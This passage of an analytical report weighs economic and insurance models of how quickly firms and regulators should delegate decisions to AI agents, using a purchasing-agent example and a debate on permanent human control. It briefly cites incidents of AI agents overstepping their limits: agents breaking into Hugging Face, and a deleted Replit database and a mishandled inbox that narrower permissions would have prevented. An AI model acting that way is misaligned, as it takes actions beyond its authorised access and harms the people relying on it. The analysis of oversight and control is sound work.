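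The study is good evidence that many specialists take a catastrophic loss of agency seriously, and its comments are a useful list of ways it might happen. The 5% to 10% figure is much weaker evidence about the actual risk. Someone deciding how much to delegate shouldn't give it the same weight as the death rate of human drivers, which is based on thousands of observed deaths.

### Scenarios with loss estimates

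Experts can only rate risks that someone has described. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) see this as the central difficulty with advanced AI, because many possible disasters are ones that nobody has imagined. People also tend to assume that the worst event they know of is the worst that can happen, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

Their proposed solution is modelled on terrorism insurance. The American government's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the time and the wind direction. With those details, an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the area.

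Carpenter and colleagues want to do this routinely for AI. One group would write detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the estimates, and the cycle would start again. Each round should move some events from the unimagined to the imagined, where someone can at least attach a number to them. In its simplest form, the model adds up the losses Z from the N(t) events that occur by time t:

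total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

This basic version assumes the losses are independent of one another and of the number of events. That would be a poor assumption for agents whose failures trigger more failures.

In the purchasing example, a scenario might begin when a model provider releases an update that changes how its agents read part numbers. The update reaches 267 factories, 30% of them install the wrong valve, and each of those loses $5 million, for a total of about $400 million. If an underwriter thinks this happens once in 500 years, the expected loss is $800,000 a year. Another underwriter might reasonably say once in 50 years, which makes the expected loss $8 million a year.

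The tenfold disagreement matters more for setting a premium than for deciding what to do. If the provider released the update to a tenth of the factories first and waited a week, a fault that appeared within that week would cost about $40 million instead of $400 million, whichever underwriter was right about its frequency. Working through a detailed scenario can help people find such a precaution even when they can't estimate the probability well.

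Vivid detail makes a scenario seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Partly for this reason, one group should write the scenarios and another should estimate their probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues also favour independence between the two groups. They expect the process to curb excessive pessimism as well as complacency, since an underwriter can give a frightening but implausible story a very low probability.

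The argument that the process yields better estimates than history alone rests on a mathematical model and its assumptions. Underwriters usually correct their estimates against insurance claims, but here they would have few claims to learn from, so the estimates could stay wrong for years without anyone noticing.

The harms that worry Kulveit and colleagues are also harder to price. If scenario writers described a city that can no longer run its welfare office without AI agents, an underwriter could estimate the cost of hiring and training new staff, but would have no comparable way to value the residents' lost say in how the city treats them.

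## How fast to delegate when harms are learned late

A company that delays delegation to avoid unknown harms also gives up the benefits in the meantime, and its employees keep making their own mistakes. Economists have modelled this trade-off, and their answers depend mostly on whether people can learn about a technology's harms without using it widely.

### The case for going slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

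A sector should switch once

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss if it can't switch back.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss covers all later years, in today's money.

In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so their product is 0.5%. With a potential loss of $1 billion, switching has to gain more than $5 million a year to be worthwhile. After twenty years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and a gain of $2.1 million a year is enough.

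The table shows what share of the economy should have switched if no disaster has happened. Both technologies start out equally good, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

| Year | New technology improves 0.6 points a year faster than the old one | 1.8 points a year faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

After the first two decades, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. It becomes more powerful, so it does more damage if it goes wrong. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. But if the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

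The inputs are too rough for the dates to serve as advice. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. The more robust result is that firms switch too early if they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. A social media platform could profit from AI disinformation that harms democracy, so one of the most harmful uses might come first. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector without changing the order, which is why the paper also considers barring the most dangerous sectors until the technology has a longer record.

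The model assumes that people learn at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. In the purchasing agent's case, a company would learn as much from ten years at 50 orders a week as from ten years at 2,000. That may be roughly true of harms that researchers can find in a laboratory, but it is false for failures that show up only in use.

### When harms show up only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, which came out in its final form in 2025, changes this assumption. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so full use always reveals the harm. If people can also undo adoption, they should adopt fully at once when

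b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0.

Here b is the benefit per period, d is the damage per period if the technology is harmful, μ is the probability that it is, and δ is today's value of a dollar in the next period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing in the second period if the first shows no harm. (The 2024 draft prints a simplified version with a sign error.)

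Suppose a manufacturer could save $10 million a year by letting agents choose all its suppliers. There is a 40% chance that this would also do $30 million of damage a year, for example by slowly filling the company's machines with poor parts. The company looks two years ahead, values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, and can return the job to its purchasing staff after a year.

If the company delegates now, it loses $2 million on average in the first year. It then knows whether the agents are harmful, and continues only if they aren't. Continuing on that condition is worth 0.9 × 60% × $10 million = $5.4 million, so delegating now is worth $3.4 million in total. The value of waiting depends on how the company can learn about the harm.

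| How the company learns about the harm | Delegate now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using the agents | $3.4 million | $0 |
| A laboratory test is sure to find it within a year | $3.4 million | $5.4 million |

In the first row, the company learns nothing by waiting, so after a year it faces the same unattractive gamble and declines it. In the second, it can wait for the laboratory to find the harm and avoid the risky first year. The best choice reverses even though the benefit, damage and odds are the same.

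Gans thinks many harms of AI belong in the first row because they depend on how people respond. Laboratory experiments can't easily show how students' motivation will change once everyone has a chatbot, or how a new social media algorithm affects people's behaviour over time. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, he thinks a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it or are very worried about them.

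However, his argument for speed is much weaker for harms that appear late. If the poor parts may take years to fail, even full use might not reveal the harm in the first year. With the numbers above, delegating now is worthwhile only if the chance of discovering the harm in that year is at least 53%. Most companies would have a far lower chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million orders, so they would take on the risk early and learn little.

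If the manufacturer can't take the job back and the chance of harm is 40%, delegating any share of the job loses money on average, so its best choice is not to delegate. If the chance of harm is 35% and the job still can't be taken back, the best choice is to delegate about 46% of it in the first year, which is worth about $0.9 million. Delegating all of it would lose about the same amount. Starting with part of the job lets the company learn about the risk while limiting how much it can't take back.

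### Speed limits and what to do with the time

People usually learn both from use and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how much further to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back. The firm is more willing to take risks than society would like, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. A regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, and looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

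The best rule is a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale she would choose herself, and revises it as she learns more. She doesn't need to tax or correct a firm that stays below the cap. The firm is more willing to take risks than she is, so if it has found a reason to be cautious, its caution is good for society too. For example, a cap might allow the purchasing agent 2,000 orders a week this quarter and up to 4,000 next quarter, and the regulator would lower the second figure if other firms reported trouble.

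The theorem gives the form of the rule but not its numbers. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they also judged that a 2023 call to pause the largest AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

Slowing down also gives people time to make a technology safer, if they use the time for that. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies this for companies that develop the most advanced AI, not for those that delegate to it. In the paper, a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will arrive more than a year late. Whether she can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

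In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. Research would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no schedule can satisfy both promises. Gan constructs a schedule that works if research is 69% as productive as assumed, in which a company does only safety research for a year and then resumes development. This schedule leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and other forecasters give much lower figures.

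If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. One of the slower schedules raises it by 5.4 percentage points in that case. Similarly, a company that keeps its agent on auto-approve for an extra year before delegating more to it is still exposed to the agent's current risk during that year. The delay makes later stages safer only if someone uses it to test the agent, fix its faults or reduce its access.

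Two other models give reasons to delegate gradually that don't depend on a disaster. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) assumes a limit on how quickly an economy can adjust. Gradual adoption is then better than adopting everything at once if it saves more in adjustment costs than it loses in postponed gains. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) studies businesses and finds no general rule to deploy faster or to wait. A limited trial is worth running if it builds abilities that the company can still use after the next AI model replaces the current one, such as a good set of test orders rather than tricks for one model's quirks.

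### What waiting costs

Acemoglu and Lensman treat the old technology as safe, but people also make harmful decisions. The purchasing agent described earlier causes average losses of $20,000 a year from wrong quantities and $500,000 a year from factory shutdowns. Suppose the employees it replaces get one order in 200 wrong, at a cost of $200 each, and shut the factory once in two million orders. At 100,000 orders a year, their errors cost $350,000 on average. Delegation then adds $170,000 a year in expected losses, rather than the full $520,000, and lowers the company's total costs if it saves more than $170,000 a year in wages.

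Driverless cars are a case where human errors are well measured. If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is right, keeping people at the wheel would have meant over 800 more injury crashes. This supports Gans's argument, because much of the evidence came from using the cars, but it is weaker support for delegating decisions whose possible damage has no limit.

The prospect of stricter rules can also delay useful inventions. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible. Some of the lost inventions might have been harmful, so the fall may also have prevented some harm.

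Comparing average losses also leaves out the risk that many copies of an agent fail at once, so an agent with the same average loss as the people it replaces could still be more dangerous to the economy.

### Reversible decisions and limited stakes

Under Acemoglu and Lensman's condition, halving the chance that a sector can't switch back also halves the gain needed to justify switching. Companies should therefore start by delegating decisions they can undo. The manufacturer could let its agent buy parts that suppliers will take back within 30 days, long before it lets the agent sign three-year contracts. But a return period helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and the wrong valve might take three months to fail, after the 30 days have passed.

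Tomašev and colleagues also argue that the response to a failure should depend on whether the task is reversible. If a reversible task fails, the system can automatically give it to another agent. If an irreversible and critical task fails, the system should stop at once or call in a person.

One proposal would limit the stakes of each action by putting agents without an established reputation under mandatory oversight and capping the value of each transaction. Agents would earn more freedom as their reputation grew. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only for the length of the task. An agent that passed part of its job to another could hand over only the access that part required. A sudden drop in an agent's reputation would automatically cancel its permissions.

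Tomašev and colleagues proposed these designs but did not test them experimentally. They also point out that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. A company could create the same problem by accident if it trusted an agent to buy steel because of its record buying stationery. The best support for limiting access is indirect. Narrower permissions would have protected both the Replit database and Summer Yue's inbox.

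A cap on each order doesn't limit total spending. An agent that places 2,000 orders a week, each just under a $2,000 cap, can spend nearly $4 million before a weekly check. The company also needs a weekly spending limit, especially because one misunderstanding can affect hundreds of orders.

### Stages long enough to learn from

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether an AI system can be released at once or must go through a trial in a sandbox, where its developer can experiment under restrictions. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow public release. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends a fixed tax on risky research and development, combined with a hard limit on experimentation. Both results are theoretical.

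A stage can justify the next one only if it includes enough decisions. Suppose the manufacturer will expand once it is 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 orders contains a serious error. By the rule of three, it needs 30,000 orders without a serious error, which takes 15 weeks at 2,000 orders a week. Before letting the agent place $500,000 orders, it might want to show that the rate is below one in a million, which would take about thirty years, as calculated earlier.

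Delegating in stages is therefore a good way to find common failures, but a single company can't use it to rule out the rarest ones. For the last and largest steps, the company has to rely on limits on the damage, tests for particular failures, and other companies' records.

Each stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo observe that some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, even if many people use the technology. If bad valves take six months to fail, a 15-week stage will end before any of them do, even if it covers 30,000 orders. It should also be possible to move the agent back a stage after an incident, as in the switching model of Yan and colleagues, which they tested only in simulation.

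### Keeping the ability to take decisions back

In the two-period example, with a 40% chance of harm that appears only in use, delegation is worth $3.4 million if the manufacturer can take the job back after a year, and nothing if it can't. As a rough estimate, the manufacturer could therefore pay up to $3.4 million to keep that option without being worse off.

One way to maintain buyers' skills is to have them place some orders themselves. If they handled 5% of the agent's 2,000 weekly orders, they would place 100 a week. At an extra $10 per order, this would cost the company about $52,000 a year. That may or may not give them enough practice, particularly with difficult purchases. The company could find out by switching the agent off for a week without warning. RAND researchers recommend minimum levels of human participation, but these would also protect little if the people involved could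 no longer do the work.

People also need an alternative to switch to when a harm appears. Gans warns that by then, an AI design may be so far ahead of its alternatives that replacing it is very difficult. He compares this to nuclear power, where military needs shaped choices that later proved hard to change. Without those needs, the choices might have favoured safety and efficiency. He wants governments to fund a variety of AI designs, even if one dominates the market. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, he also argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, and for reforms that would make AI adoption easier to reverse.

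### Pricing losses before deployment

Suppose the purchasing agent saves $4 on each order compared with an employee. Its ordinary errors cost 20 cents an order, so it looks profitable in about nine years out of ten. But the rare shutdown adds an average cost of $5 an order, so the company loses $1.20 an order on average. A company that estimated this loss beforehand would reduce the risk of a shutdown before delegating, or keep the employee.

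Xu and colleagues propose using insurance to decide when to delegate. They estimate the loss for each job from the customer's assets, the kind of task and the record of the agent's actions. The premium covers the expected loss plus an extra charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Automation is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds the total of the premium, the cost of controls and any risk the company still bears. The agent pauses for human review only when the review is expected to save more than it costs.

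In a test on simulated customers, charging everyone the same price for the same product gave an average error of about $17,700 a job, and this pricing cut it to $569. The uniform price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a job and undercharged some financial customers by up to $55,000. Uniform prices would therefore subsidise some of the most dangerous uses.

The improvement is less impressive because the researchers' own rules determined how large each loss was. The small error shows that their method can reproduce losses that follow those rules, but not that it can predict what insurers would have to pay. Experts accepted 295 of 300 assigned values, which supports the rules but is no substitute for data on real claims.

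The researchers also tested controls on 1,000 real records of an agent's coding work. The controls reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, though the dollar amounts were again calculated. On a larger set of coding records, their risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one only about 64% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This is the closest any of these rules has come to a test on agents at work, but the work was software, where mistakes are unusually easy to see.

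An accurate premium moves losses to the insurer but doesn't by itself prevent them. For failures that hit many customers at once, Xu and colleagues suggest limits on cover, reinsurance or government support. They think pricing can work only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions, because otherwise no comparable record exists. An agent that moves from placing orders to setting budgets has a new role, so its old premium no longer fits.

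### Whether some decisions should always stay with people

All of these rules let delegation grow as the evidence improves. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector eventually switches if no disaster occurs, because the estimated risk keeps falling. Others think some decisions should never be delegated, however good the record. Tomašev and colleagues note that a fully autonomous agent would have to make moral decisions, and say that people may never choose to allow this.

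In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether humans should hand decisions to AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

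Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its own report.

Amodei's distinction works well for clear cases such as a driverless taxi, which few people would say undermines democracy. Many small tasks can add up to governing, though. Deciding one welfare claim is a task, but if an agent decides every claim in a country, its reading of an ambiguous rule becomes national policy, even though nobody gave it the power to make policy. A workable limit would have to consider how many decisions an agent makes and whether they determine other decisions, as well as each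 decision by itself.

On November 30, UK prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The best argument for a permanent limit is that people who keep the power to take decisions back can delegate more later, while people who give that power away may be unable to recover it. This is a strong reason to let people keep decisions such as who may expand an agent's authority or shut it down. It is a much weaker reason to forbid delegating ordinary tasks, where a ban could cause deaths every year if agents made fewer mistakes than people. Human control also isn't always good for most people, since it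 includes a dictator's control of AI.

Burnham's principle would also need a definition of control. An agreement that required only a human signature could leave effective authority with an agent, because a minister who signs whatever it recommends has only formal authority over the decision.
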